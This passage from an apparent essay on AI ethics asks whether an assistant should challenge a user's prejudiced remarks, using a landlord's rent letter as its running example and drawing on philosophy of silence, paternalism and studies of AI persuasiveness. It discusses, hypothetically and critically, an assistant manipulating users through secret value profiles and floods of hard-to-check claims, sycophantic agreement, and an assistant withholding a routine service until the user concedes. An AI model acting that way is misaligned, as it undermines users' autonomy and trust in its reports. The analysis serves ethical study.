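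Lackey replies that people often keep quiet for reasons other than agreement. They may be shy, tired or thinking about a sick relative. They may be saving their objections for something more important, or have too little power to object safely, like a prisoner listening to a guard. In some cultures silence can express either agreement or disagreement, and even people who grew up there can find it hard to tell which. Goldberg treats such cases as exceptions, but Lackey argues that they are too common for that, and that others usually cannot tell why someone is silent.

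Few of these reasons apply to an assistant, which is not afraid of the landlord and has no sick relatives. But its silence isn't necessarily better evidence of agreement than a person's, because the landlord asked it for a letter, which is an ordinary reason not to comment. Few people would assume that a typist agreed with everything a client dictated. Nobody appears to have measured whether users take an assistant's silence as agreement, and the answer may depend on how the assistant usually behaves.

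If an assistant often objects to prejudiced statements, users may read more into its silence. Lackey observes that when someone has always spoken up about a certain kind of wrong, their silence about a new case can be more significant than other people's. She also imagines a witness who knows that two murder suspects are both innocent. If the witness clears the first and says nothing about the second, the police may reasonably conclude that the second is guilty. If an assistant corrects the landlord about one nationality and then ignores a remark about another, the landlord may likewise think the second remark was accurate. A developer that trains an assistant to object sometimes has to consider what users will infer when it doesn't.

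### What a speaker takes for granted

Silence can help a prejudice spread even when nobody takes it for agreement. In talks summarised in Stockholm University's *Wedberg Lectures 2022* (2022), the philosopher Rae Langton explains how this happens through presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted without stating them. Someone who says "Even George could win" presupposes that George is a weak candidate. If nobody questions this, the conversation usually carries on as if everyone had accepted it. Philosophers, following David Lewis, call this accommodation.

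Langton calls a presupposition that gives listeners new information "back-door testimony". If someone says "Even George could win", a listener who has never heard of George learns that he is a poor candidate, although nobody has argued for it. Similarly, listeners can give a speaker authority by going along when the speaker talks as if they had it. Langton says listeners sometimes need to "stop helping", and they can block the process by asking, for example, "Wait a minute, what do you mean 'even'?"

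Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, applies a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to speech. Some legal rules impose duties, such as the duty not to steal, while others create powers, such as the power to make a will. Someone who ignores the conditions for a valid will commits no offence, but the document has no legal effect. Langton suggests that harmful speech may also depend on conditions that other people can disrupt. A listener can contradict the speech or undermine the power that makes it harmful. She calls the work exploratory and says it still lacks an account of the social rules that give ordinary speech such powers.

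The landlord's "they never pay" is an open claim, which a listener can deny. "Make it firm, you know what tenants from there are like" would presuppose the stereotype instead. At the dinner party, a guest who had never heard the stereotype might pick it up from this second remark, and the friend could prevent that by asking, "What are they like?" A private chat has no such guest, and the landlord already believes the stereotype, so Langton's account gives little reason to think that the assistant's silence will spread it.

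Accommodation can still affect the assistant's own work. Small models have gone along with stereotypes that a scripted user introduced earlier in the conversation. If the landlord later asks for a checklist for choosing tenants, an assistant that has treated the stereotype as settled might include nationality as a criterion. The assistant can avoid this by leaving the stereotype out of its work, without telling the landlord that it disagrees.

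Caponetto and Cepollaro (2022) propose an alternative to blocking that they call bending, in which a listener deliberately responds as if the speaker had said something less harmful. The assistant might write, "Late rent is a worry, so I've put the due date first." This is polite and does not support the stereotype, but the landlord may not notice any disagreement.

Neither method is likely to do much by itself. Barnes argues in *Presupposition and Propaganda* that Langton's model concentrates too much on individual remarks and too little on their wider context. The landlord has probably heard the same stereotype from other landlords, and will probably hear it again whatever the assistant replies.

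### When the assistant writes the letter

An assistant that writes the letter does more than stay silent, because it helps the landlord act. Whether it also helps spread the prejudice depends on what the letter says. Any landlord might send a polite reminder about two weeks' rent. But if the letter says that tenants from that country are known for not paying, the assistant has helped take an insult from a private chat to someone it concerns.

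A letter can also discriminate without mentioning nationality. Suppose the landlord normally sends a friendly reminder after two weeks, but this time asks for a threat of eviction because of where the tenant comes from. An assistant that writes the threat acts on the stereotype, even if it has no attitude towards the tenant. People can discriminate in this way too, when they carry out someone else's wishes without sharing the prejudice behind them. The assistant can check for this by asking whether it would write the same letter to a tenant of any other nationality with the same payment record.

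### What an objection achieves without an audience

At the dinner party, an objection may benefit the other guests even if the landlord ignores it. *Following Prejudiced Behavior, Confrontation Restores Local Anti-Bias Social Norms* (Li, Noland and Monteith, 2024) tested this in three experiments with 1,308 participants. The experiments measured participants' beliefs about whether people in a place behave in a biased way (a descriptive norm) and whether they approve of bias (an injunctive norm).

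*Confronting workplace prejudice can reset social norms* (Dolan, 2024) describes experiments set in imaginary workplaces. In the first, 342 people listened to a recording of colleagues discussing hiring in a break room. Some heard no prejudiced comment, while others heard one about Mexican people that a colleague challenged, either alone or with support from other colleagues. The second experiment, with 404 people, added a version in which silence followed the comment.

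When someone challenged a prejudiced comment, participants believed more strongly that people at the company did not behave in a biased way than when no one spoke up. The challenge also restored their belief that colleagues disapproved of bias to the level found among people who had heard no prejudiced comment. In the second experiment, hearing a challenge also led participants to expect stronger penalties for biased behaviour and affected their intentions to control their own biases.

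In the third experiment, 562 Black and white Americans read a transcript that included anti-Black bias. Both groups perceived stronger norms against bias when someone challenged it. A challenge also made participants feel that people like them would be safer at the company. For Black participants, a challenge was particularly effective when other colleagues supported it.

These results are good evidence that a challenge changes what observers think a workplace accepts. They don't show that observers behave differently, since none of them worked at the company. The comments were also blatant, and Li suggests that when a remark is subtle, observers may instead decide the challenger is oversensitive.

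The challenge undid the comment's effect on participants' view of what their colleagues approve of. When the landlord writes to an assistant in a private chat, no observers have lost confidence in a shared norm, so an objection has no such effect to undo.

A private objection may have some advantages for the person challenged. Huang and Evans (2026) studied responses to sexism and found support for challenging it in public, because this reinforces norms of civility, and for comforting the woman concerned in private. But their final study, of 253 American men, suggests that a public challenge may worsen the attitudes and behaviour of the man who receives it. An assistant objects in private, so it cannot reinforce those norms publicly, but it may avoid this harm.

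The remaining argument is mostly about the effect on the landlord. People challenged by other people tend to use fewer stereotypes, although their prejudiced beliefs barely change. There is little evidence about unrequested challenges from an assistant. A private challenge could also affect other people if the landlord went on to object to their remarks. In *From confronted to confronter?*, a challenge led people to report watching both themselves and others for bias, but people who notice a prejudiced remark may not object to it.

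### Whether scale can replace an audience

Unlike the friend at dinner, an assistant can respond in a similar way to millions of people. Suppose it has 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,000 contains a prejudiced remark, and it objects every time. That would be 100,000 objections a day. If only one in 200 led someone to treat a member of the targeted group more fairly, that would be 500 people a day. These figures are invented, but an effect too small to matter in one conversation could matter across all of them.

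However, adding up private effects is different from creating a shared norm. Participants in the norm experiments saw one colleague object in front of others, and so learned something about the group. The landlord sees only one chat and does not know what the assistant tells other landlords. Even if the company publicised its policy, the landlord would learn what the company disapproves of, which may be weak evidence of the neighbours' views.

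Lackey argues that 35 objections from one person carry less weight than one objection each from 35 people, because the lone objector gets a reputation as a complainer. Users may similarly treat an assistant's objections as one company's habit, however many people receive them. An assistant with many users also repeats its mistakes many times, including objecting to people who were only quoting someone else.

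### Who has the duty

Even when objecting would do some good, that doesn't mean everyone must do it every time. Lackey compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity, which philosophers call an imperfect duty because people have some choice about when and how to fulfil it. Keeping a promise is a perfect duty, because someone who has promised to visit Rose in hospital on Tuesday cannot fulfil it by visiting George instead.

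Lackey thinks that groups often share the duty to object, and that an individual's share depends on what other people do and on the individual's own position. If one guest corrects the landlord effectively, the friend may not need to add anything, and doing so might even be cruel if the landlord is already embarrassed. People with more knowledge, credibility and security should usually do more, because their objections are more likely to work and less likely to get them fired.

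By these standards, an assistant might seem to have a large share of the duty to object. Nobody else can object in a private chat, and the assistant may know the relevant facts. It also cannot lose its job, so it lacks the usual excuse that objecting is risky. But the premise that objecting is only a modest burden also has to cover the burden on the user, who may waste time reading the objection or feel wrongly accused.

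Lackey argues that objections are also a limited resource, because people stop listening to someone who objects to everything. An assistant can produce any number of corrections, but a landlord who has skipped the first three will probably skip the fourth, even if it is about something much more serious.

The duty becomes strict in what Lackey calls epistemic rescues. For example, a cancer researcher hears a colleague praise a treatment that the researcher has tested for three years and found ineffective and often harmful. The colleague has made a specific mistake that may lead to serious harm, and the researcher can correct it. The case is fairly similar if the landlord writes, "I'm rejecting tomorrow's applicant because people from there never pay", since a particular person is about to lose a home. The remark in the request for a reminder letter is much less urgent, so even a human listener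 would have some choice about whether to respond.

The freedom to choose when to object is harder to extend to an assistant. A person can reasonably object to one remark and let another pass because they are tired. If an assistant objected to one landlord's prejudiced remark and ignored an identical remark from another, the difference would be arbitrary. Its developer therefore has to turn a flexible duty into a policy about which kinds of remark deserve a response.

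### Objections to extending the duty to assistants

Lackey defines an objection as an assertion meant to correct the record, so an assistant can object without blaming anyone. This answers the criticism that an assistant lacks the standing to reprimand users, though people do tend to see moral feedback from an AI as less appropriate than the same feedback from a person. Another criticism is that an assistant may be unable to have duties at all, but its developer can still have them.

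A critic could also say that a duty shared by a community need not fall on its tools. Nobody expects a word processor to object to a prejudiced letter. Unlike a word processor, an assistant can recognise the claim and often volunteers information on other subjects, but being able to object does not oblige it to. The better reply is again that the duty falls on the developer, which belongs to the community and has unusual knowledge and reach. But the developer might do its share in other ways, such as making sure the assistant answers accurately when someone asks about tenants. The landlord's friends can also object if they hear the remark.

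Objecting may also entrench a claim by repeating it. This is a reasonable concern when the audience has never heard the claim, but the landlord has just made it. In the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, people discussed a theory they believed for a whole conversation and became less confident in it on average. The assistant can also avoid most of the repetition by writing that 91% of tenants from the country paid on time, without restating the claim that they never pay.

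The user may belong to the group concerned. Someone from the country might write, "We never pay on time, we're hopeless", as a joke or out of frustration, and the assistant may not know the writer's nationality. A reproach on behalf of the group would then be absurd. *Honour across borders* notes that objecting can help people targeted by prejudice to cope with it, so they may have their own reasons for choosing when to object. However, a member of the group can still make a false claim about it, and the payment figures would be just as accurate whoever asked. This objection supports asking what the user means before correcting them, and is another reason not to reproach them.

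These replies support some kinds of objection more than others, but philosophers have written little about what makes an objection good. Aird argues in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly* that this question comes before the question of duty, because knowing that one ought to object is of little use without knowing how to do it well.

### Not endorsing and not assisting

A duty to object requires more of the assistant than a duty not to endorse or assist prejudice, which only requires it to leave certain things out. The assistant can fulfil the second duty by writing an ordinary reminder, without calling tenants from the country a risk or making the letter harsher because of their nationality.

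The case for the weaker duty doesn't depend on an audience or on the assistant's moral standing. A false statement that supports the landlord's belief can do harm even if it comes from a mere tool, and research on sycophancy suggests that agreement makes people more confident in their views. The assistant can also fulfill the duty without taking any of the user's attention. If it has misunderstood an innocent remark, a letter that treats the tenant like any other does no harm, whereas an objection might offend the user.

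The weaker duty can still require the assistant to refuse openly, for example when a user asks for a letter demanding a double deposit only from tenants of one nationality. Leaving the nationality out of the letter would not be enough, because only those tenants would receive the demand. Honesty would usually require the assistant to explain why it was refusing.

When a user asks a direct question, the duty to answer honestly and the duty to object require nearly the same response. If the landlord asks, "They never pay, do they?", the assistant cannot answer honestly without correcting the claim. Saying that most of them pay on time is already a correction, and this time the landlord has asked whether the claim is true.

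## Autonomy, paternalism and the power to persuade

A landlord may resent it when an assistant brings up, unasked, whether tenants from a certain country pay their rent. One complaint is that the assistant is being paternalistic, treating the landlord like a child instead of respecting their autonomy, meaning their ability to decide by their own reasoning what to believe and do. Another is that no company should have so much influence over what so many people think. The two complaints need different answers, because a correction that respects each user could still give one company too much power when its assistant repeats it to millions.

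### Three conditions for paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

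If the assistant writes the rent reminder and adds the payment figures for tenants from that country, the second condition holds, because the landlord never agreed to a correction. The third may hold too, if the developer simply thinks people are better off with accurate beliefs. But the first does not hold. Dworkin's clear cases of interference are threats of bodily force, lies, withholding information that someone has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions. The landlord has the letter, has lost no options and can ignore the figures.

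John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, drew a similar line. Cholbi (2016) points out in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that Mill ruled out compulsion and control for a person's own good but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating.

The charge is stronger against some other things an assistant might do. The table assumes that the landlord has consented to none of them.

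| What the assistant does | Does it interfere? | Is it only for the landlord's good? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a correction to the letter | No | Perhaps |
| Holds back the letter until the landlord accepts the correction | Yes, by imposing a condition | Yes, if the aim is to improve the landlord |
| Secretly selects what the landlord reads about tenants | Yes, by withholding information | Yes, if the aim is the same |
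| Repeats a lecture in every conversation | Increasingly, as it becomes harder to avoid | Yes, if the aim is the same |
| Refuses to demand a double deposit from one nationality | It limits the help available | No, it protects tenants |

Withholding the letter is the clearest case. The landlord would have to profess a belief to get a routine service, and might say anything to get it, so professing the belief would not even show that the landlord had changed their mind.

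Refusing to write the deposit demand isn't paternalistic, because the refusal is meant to protect tenants from the landlord, not the landlord from a mistake. The same is true of any objection the assistant makes for the tenants' sake. Such an objection still needs a justification, including some reason to think it will help them. A good purpose also doesn't excuse lying, such as inventing a statistic to protect tenants, even though that wouldn't be paternalistic.

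Motives are often mixed, and Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in the third condition is too strong. A developer might want both to protect tenants and to make landlords better people. Dworkin calls the second aim moral paternalism, which seeks to improve someone's character instead of their health or finances. If the assistant reproaches a landlord to improve his or her character, that comes closer to moral paternalism than a correction does.

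An assistant can also be paternalistic by keeping quiet. Cholbi's account of paternalism includes withholding information for another person's benefit. Bondy (2024) describes epistemic paternalism as, roughly, interfering in people's inquiries so that they end up with better beliefs. Suppose the landlord asks how often tenants from that country pay late, and the true answer is 9%, against 6% for all tenants. An assistant that withheld these figures because the landlord might draw the wrong conclusion would interfere with the landlord's thinking far more than one that gave both figures and disagreed with "never".

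### What a correction implies about the user

Some philosophers define paternalism partly by what the paternalist thinks of the other person. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Fox (2019) gives the example of two brothers. Angus is trying to give up smoking. Malcolm expects him to fail, so he goes round the local shops every morning and buys up Angus's favourite brand. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, but treats him like a child by working around his judgement instead of talking to him.

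Fox sets out two influential definitions of paternalism. In Seana Shiffrin's, paternalists aim to affect a person or that person's legitimate sphere of control. They substitute their own judgement or agency for the other person's, on matters that concern that person's interests or are rightly theirs to decide, because they regard their own as in some way superior. Shiffrin does not require them to be acting for the other person's benefit.

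Jonathan Quong restores that requirement. In his account, a paternalist tries to benefit someone in a situation they face because of a negative judgement about their ability to handle it well, even with the relevant information.

Quong's last assumption matters a great deal in the landlord's case. Telling the landlord a figure they have probably never seen implies nothing about how well they can reason, but telling them a third time implies that they failed to take it in. Tone matters for a similar reason. An assistant that says "The figures I have show that 91% paid on time" leaves the landlord to draw the conclusion, whereas saying "It's important to remember that we shouldn't judge people by where they come from" implies that the landlord has never thought about fairness.

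Fox argues that paternalism insults people in the same way as any other failure to respect someone as an agent. Paternalists act out of concern for the other person, which softens the insult and partly excuses them. An assistant may not have this excuse, because its developer set the policy for millions of strangers, and it is doubtful that the assistant cares about the landlord as Malcolm cares about Angus.

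Giving someone reasons can be disrespectful even when the reasons are good. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it can be paternalistic when distrust of the person's agency motivates it, when it conveys that distrust, and when it intrudes on their sphere of agency. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that when it is, the wrong lies in going against the person's will. If Tsai is right, even a single condescending correction could be objectionable. On the other account, it matters more whether the landlord has said they only want the letter.

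An assistant's silence can also express distrust of the user. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that giving people reasons to change their minds on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. A developer that believes prejudiced people can't listen to reason, and so trains its assistant never to disagree, has a lower opinion of the landlord than one that lets the assistant offer evidence.

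Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that some disrespect is hard to avoid when a belief is central to someone's identity. Suppose the landlord's closest friends are other landlords who all say the same thing about these tenants. A persuader who ignores those friendships is insensitive to what the landlord might lose. Saying "You only believe it because your friends do" insults the landlord's intelligence, and quietly working around the friendships is manipulative.

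Marshall nevertheless supports persuasion in many cases, but claims that it is often morally bad in some way, even when the harm it prevents matters more. The claim applies to attempts to change someone's beliefs significantly, so it is a better argument against a long campaign than against one sentence of disagreement. A passing remark may also have little to do with the landlord's identity.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

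Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and letting them judge those reasons. Coercion means putting so much pressure on someone, usually with a threat, that they cannot reasonably be expected to resist. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from both, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups their theories into three kinds, which treat manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. None easily covers every familiar example. Nagging, for instance, involves pressure but no trickery.

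An assistant that wanted to change the landlord's mind could use several tactics, and these raise different problems.

Giving evidence is rational persuasion if the evidence is accurate and the assistant selects it fairly. Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that precisely targeted messages can mislead even when they contain only rational arguments, because the sender decides who sees which arguments. An assistant could mislead the landlord in a similar way by saying that 91% of tenants from the country paid on time and leaving out the 94% for all tenants. The first figure is true, but the landlord needs both to see the small gap between them.

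**Inducing guilt** is a standard example of manipulation, but the same encyclopedia entry suggests that it may not be manipulative if the other person is planning something seriously immoral. On the trickery view, it depends on whether the guilt is appropriate. "This tenant has done nothing to earn a harsher letter" might make the landlord feel guilty, but only by stating a relevant fact. "Imagine their children sleeping in the street because of you" would be grossly disproportionate to a request for a polite reminder. Guilt may help people control their prejudice after a challenge, but that doesn't entitle an assistant to induce as much of it as possible.

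**Tailoring an appeal to the user's moral profile** is harder to judge. Crabtree and colleagues gave their chatbot a profile of each participant's values, and an ordinary assistant might build one from months of conversations. Suppose the assistant concludes that the landlord values loyalty and tradition, and so describes the tenants as hard-working families devoted to their new country. Even if the description is true, the landlord doesn't know that the assistant chose it to appeal to those values.

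Teachers also adapt their explanations to their students, so tailoring is not always manipulative. The problem is the secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging, and defines it as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Tailoring arguments to the secret profile fits this definition well. The assistant could avoid manipulation by saying, "You've told me that loyalty matters to you, so this may interest you", and by using only arguments it would be willing to give to anyone.

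Openness alone doesn't make an influence acceptable, however, because people who nag or use guilt usually do so openly. An assistant that held back the letter until the landlord conceded would be just as open. This would usually be manipulative pressure rather than coercion, since the landlord could write the letter without help or use another assistant. It would come closer to coercion if the landlord urgently needed the help and had no alternative.

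### How persuasive AI models are

These distinctions matter more because AI models can be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Participants did not know whether their partner was human, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers told the models to persuade people by giving them information.

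Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group moved participants' ratings compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
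|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models shifted opinion by about 13 points. Of the participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

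The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and their checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

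The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot inaccurate claims. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the statements again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

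Chen and colleagues found no such advantage for AI in 2025, when they compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Their chatbot was an older model and typically wrote about 280 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the models in the newer study wrote in an average reply. The two results are therefore consistent if AI's persuasiveness comes from the volume of text it produces.

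These experiments concerned policies and charity, so they don't show how far an AI could shift a prejudice. But they suggest that an assistant uses very little of its persuasive power when it corrects the landlord in one sentence. It would use much more if it replied with several pages of claims, which would be more than the landlord could check. Even if every claim gave the landlord a reason to reconsider, so many at once could overwhelm the landlord's judgement instead of informing it.

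### One company's judgement in many conversations

A friend who corrects the landlord is one voice among many, while an assistant may say the same thing to every landlord who uses it. Suppose a million landlords each ask a different friend about a disputed claim, and each friend has a 90% chance of being right. About 100,000 landlords get the wrong answer, but they can discover this by comparing answers. Suppose instead that they all ask one assistant, which is right on 90% of such claims and gives everyone the same answer. On the other 10%, all million landlords get the same wrong answer. The number of wrong answers is the same on average, but when the assistant is wrong, there may be nobody with the right answer to correct the others.

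Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive models could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. Their finding that people rarely notice false claims makes this more worrying, because a company could not rely on its users to catch its errors.

They also identify some limits, including that people have to be willing to hold long conversations and that persuasion fades. Getting people's attention also costs money. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a political campaign would spend $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, and that the chatbot would be harder to scale. The developer of a popular assistant avoids most of that cost.

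An assistant's corrections may be less objectionable if they follow general rules. *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner, 2023) argues that paternalism by the state is in one respect less objectionable than paternalism between individuals, partly because general laws are less likely to stigmatise anyone. Likewise, an assistant that corrects a false claim whoever makes it passes no judgement on the individual user. It loses that advantage if it uses a personal profile to decide whom to correct and how. However, a company lacks an elected government's authority to make rules for everyone.

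### Silence and agreement also influence people

A developer that trains its assistant to keep quiet still influences people. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar point about nudges, which steer people by changing how choices appear without removing any. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and whatever is there will sell better. An assistant that agrees with the landlord will probably strengthen the landlord's belief, as research on sycophancy suggests. One that says nothing leaves the belief unopposed. If it stays silent in every conversation, the company behind it is also applying its own judgement on a very large scale.

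However, even if some influence is inevitable, that doesn't justify every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, an assistant can't help having some effect on the landlord, but its developer is still responsible for any effect it deliberately sets out to produce.

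Together, these arguments show that silence, like an objection, needs a justification, and that the choice of response should depend partly on how it would influence the user. Agreeing would influence the landlord with a falsehood, whereas an accurate figure would give them something to reason with. Silence does neither, so it is easier to defend when the remark is irrelevant to the task than when the landlord is about to act on it.

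### False claims and contested values

Whether the landlord is wrong about a fact or holds an unpopular value also matters. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists from strong ones. Weak paternalists would interfere only when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, while strong paternalists would also interfere with the ends. A weak paternalist would stop someone from jumping out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important.

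The landlord presumably wants tenants who pay on time. Rejecting reliable applicants because of a false belief about their nationality defeats that aim, so correcting the belief serves the landlord's own goal. Arguing with a user who wants the council to house citizens first would more often mean trying to change the user's goals.

Many statements combine a factual claim with a value judgment. Suppose a manager writes, "Mothers of small children belong at home, and they're always off sick anyway." The second half is a factual claim that attendance records could contradict. The first half is a view about family life that some people hold for religious reasons and others consider sexist. Conservative critics complain that assistants treat traditional opinions like this one as prejudice. Critics on the other side object that treating women's equal place at work as an open question is already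 a concession to prejudice. Developers have to decide which opinions an assistant should challenge, and both groups will disagree with the decision.

One answer is liberal neutrality, the view that a state should not promote one idea of the good life over others that reasonable citizens hold. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Jonathan Quong have defended it in different forms. People who think carefully and in good faith still disagree about religion, family and national loyalty. Everyone has to live under the state's power, so on this view, using that power to promote one side's ideals fails to treat the others as equals.

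An AI company can't fine or imprison anyone, and users can leave. But if most people use assistants made by a handful of companies, they may find the same values in all of them, and they can't vote the companies out. A neutralist can add that ownership changes, and people who are pleased that an assistant promotes their values today might object if new owners used the same power to promote the opposite ones. By this reasoning, the assistant should correct the claim about sick leave but not volunteer an opinion on whether mothers should work.

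Opponents reply that a liberal society was never neutral about everything. Fox (2016) discusses Corey Brettschneider, who argues that the state must permit discriminatory views but also has a responsibility to explain its founding principles, rebut hateful opinions and try to persuade citizens to adopt its values. The state protects a racist's freedom of speech because it regards citizens as free and equal, and it would be odd for it not to say so. Other philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, reject neutrality more broadly and think institutions may help people live well. A practical objection to neutrality is that the manager is in the conversation and the mothers are not, so an assistant that declines to take sides may in effect favour the manager.

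Fox thinks Brettschneider pays too little attention to the dangers of non-rational persuasion. That concern applies at least as much to a company whose models can be more persuasive than professional canvassers. Even if equality is a founding principle and not one value among others, that doesn't mean an assistant may use guilt or secret profiles to promote it.

The two sides are closer than they seem on the clearest cases. Rawls's reasonable citizen accepts others as free and equal, so a neutralist need not treat "people from there are worth less than us" as just another opinion. And someone who rejects neutrality can still think that an assistant should not campaign about council housing. The hard cases are remarks like the manager's, where people disagree about whether the speaker is denying women's equality or describing a good family life. Neither theory gives a developer special authority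 to settle that question for everyone.

### Disclosure, consent and user settings

A developer might try to resolve the conflict by being open about what its assistant does. Telling people they are talking to an AI changes little. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that said it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human, immediately and five weeks later. The developer could more usefully publish the kinds of remark the assistant responds to and have it explain why it is raising a subject. That would make the influence less hidden, but it would not make a weak argument better or a flood of claims easier to check.

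Cholbi holds that an intervention is not paternalistic if the person has agreed to it, so a landlord who writes "tell me if I'm being unfair" has little reason to object when the assistant does. Accepting a company's terms of service is much weaker evidence of consent, since few people read them. Marshall argues that even an explicit invitation has limits, because people who ask others to change their minds may not realise what they could lose by adopting a new belief. A landlord who asks for honesty has not agreed to hours of argument that might lead them to fall out with their friends.

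A setting that lets users turn unrequested comments on or off would respect their different preferences. The developer would still have to choose the default, and defaults affect behaviour. Dworkin cites pension schemes, in which automatic enrolment raises saving rates even though employees can easily opt out. The users most attached to a prejudice would also probably be among the first to turn the comments off, which is their right if the comments are only for their own benefit.

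Tenants have no access to the landlord's settings, and the landlord cannot consent on their behalf. The landlord can therefore use a setting to choose whether the assistant comments on a passing remark, but not to permit it to confirm that the tenants never pay or to write a demand for a double deposit that only one nationality will receive.

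## When to challenge: the criteria tested on cases

Even if users can turn off unrequested comments, a developer has to decide which remarks the assistant should respond to by default, and how. The following six questions are one proposal for deciding this.

1. Is the claim false, or does it express a value on which people reasonably disagree?
2. Has the user asked the assistant to agree with the remark or act on it?
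3. Who could suffer because of it, and how soon?
4. How sure is the assistant of what the user means?
5. Does the remark matter to the task?
6. What has the user invited?

If the user asks for agreement or action, the assistant should at a minimum avoid endorsing a prejudice or helping someone discriminate, whatever the other criteria suggest. Possible harm is the main reason to go further and object, especially when someone is about to make a decision about a particular person. Relevance and invitation affect whether the user can fairly complain of an interruption. Doubt about the user's meaning affects how the assistant should reply, and the difference between facts and values affects what it should say. For example, it can correct a false claim about tenants, but it has no similar authority to settle how many immigrants a country should admit.

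The proposal is open to dispute, partly because it doesn't specify how much weight each question should get. Two developers could answer all six in the same way and still train their assistants differently. Someone who believes in a strong duty to object might ignore relevance, since a false belief about tenants is just as false when the user has asked for help with a letter. Another person, worried about the power of AI companies, might base the decision almost entirely on whether the user invited a challenge.

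In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted the AI to be impartial. But they were describing AI in general, and someone who dislikes political persuasion may not mind a correction about rent payments.

### What counsellors, helplines and teachers do

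Counsellors face a similar choice when a client who came to them about something else makes a prejudiced comment. Mbroh and Najjab (2020), in *Prejudiced patients*, write that psychologists' commitment to social justice seems to require them to address the comment, while their commitment to the therapy seems to require them to ignore it.

While Bailey MacLeod was training as a counsellor, a client expressed racial stereotypes, and supervisors had little advice to offer. In *Addressing clients' prejudices in counseling* (Counseling Today, 2014), MacLeod warns that ignoring such comments can be a form of collusion, but that a clumsy response can leave the client feeling ashamed or misunderstood. MacLeod advises counsellors to consider first how the prejudice relates to the client's goals, what purpose it serves for the client, how much the client wants to change, and what their own motives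 are. An assistant can usually tell whether a remark bears on the user's goal, but seldom what purpose the belief serves, which a counsellor may learn over weeks of sessions.

In *Making psychiatry moral again*, McConnell, Broome and Savulescu (2022) argue that psychiatrists should normally help patients to act on their own moral beliefs without disputing those beliefs. They give the example of a man who thinks his violent outbursts towards his ex-partner are justified and harmless. In therapy he remembers his own father's outbursts, realises how his anger affects his young son, and revises his view.

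In their account, a psychiatrist should try to change the content of a moral belief only if it is unreasonable and interferes with treatment. Roughly, a belief is unreasonable if it fails to treat other people as free and equal or is intolerant of reasonable views. The reasonableness test helps separate prejudice from contested values, and the condition about treatment resembles the question of relevance. But a psychiatrist's main responsibility is to the patient, whereas an assistant's strongest reason to object is often the interests of someone else, such as a tenant.

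They suggest that a psychiatrist might present another moral position favourably "while appearing to remain neutral". This would be a bad model for an assistant, because an assistant that did it would be manipulating the user.

Several professions recommend starting gently. Dawson's *How do we address racism in therapy?* (2020) describes a scale of responses that a group of British mental health practitioners discussed. After a single racist remark, the practitioner would briefly say that the service does not tolerate discrimination and return to the client's problem. If the remarks continued, the practitioner might ask the client for evidence, and eventually stop working with them. The British Red Cross's *Abusive callers* advises helpline staff to challenge a caller tentatively, then more directly, and finally to hang up.

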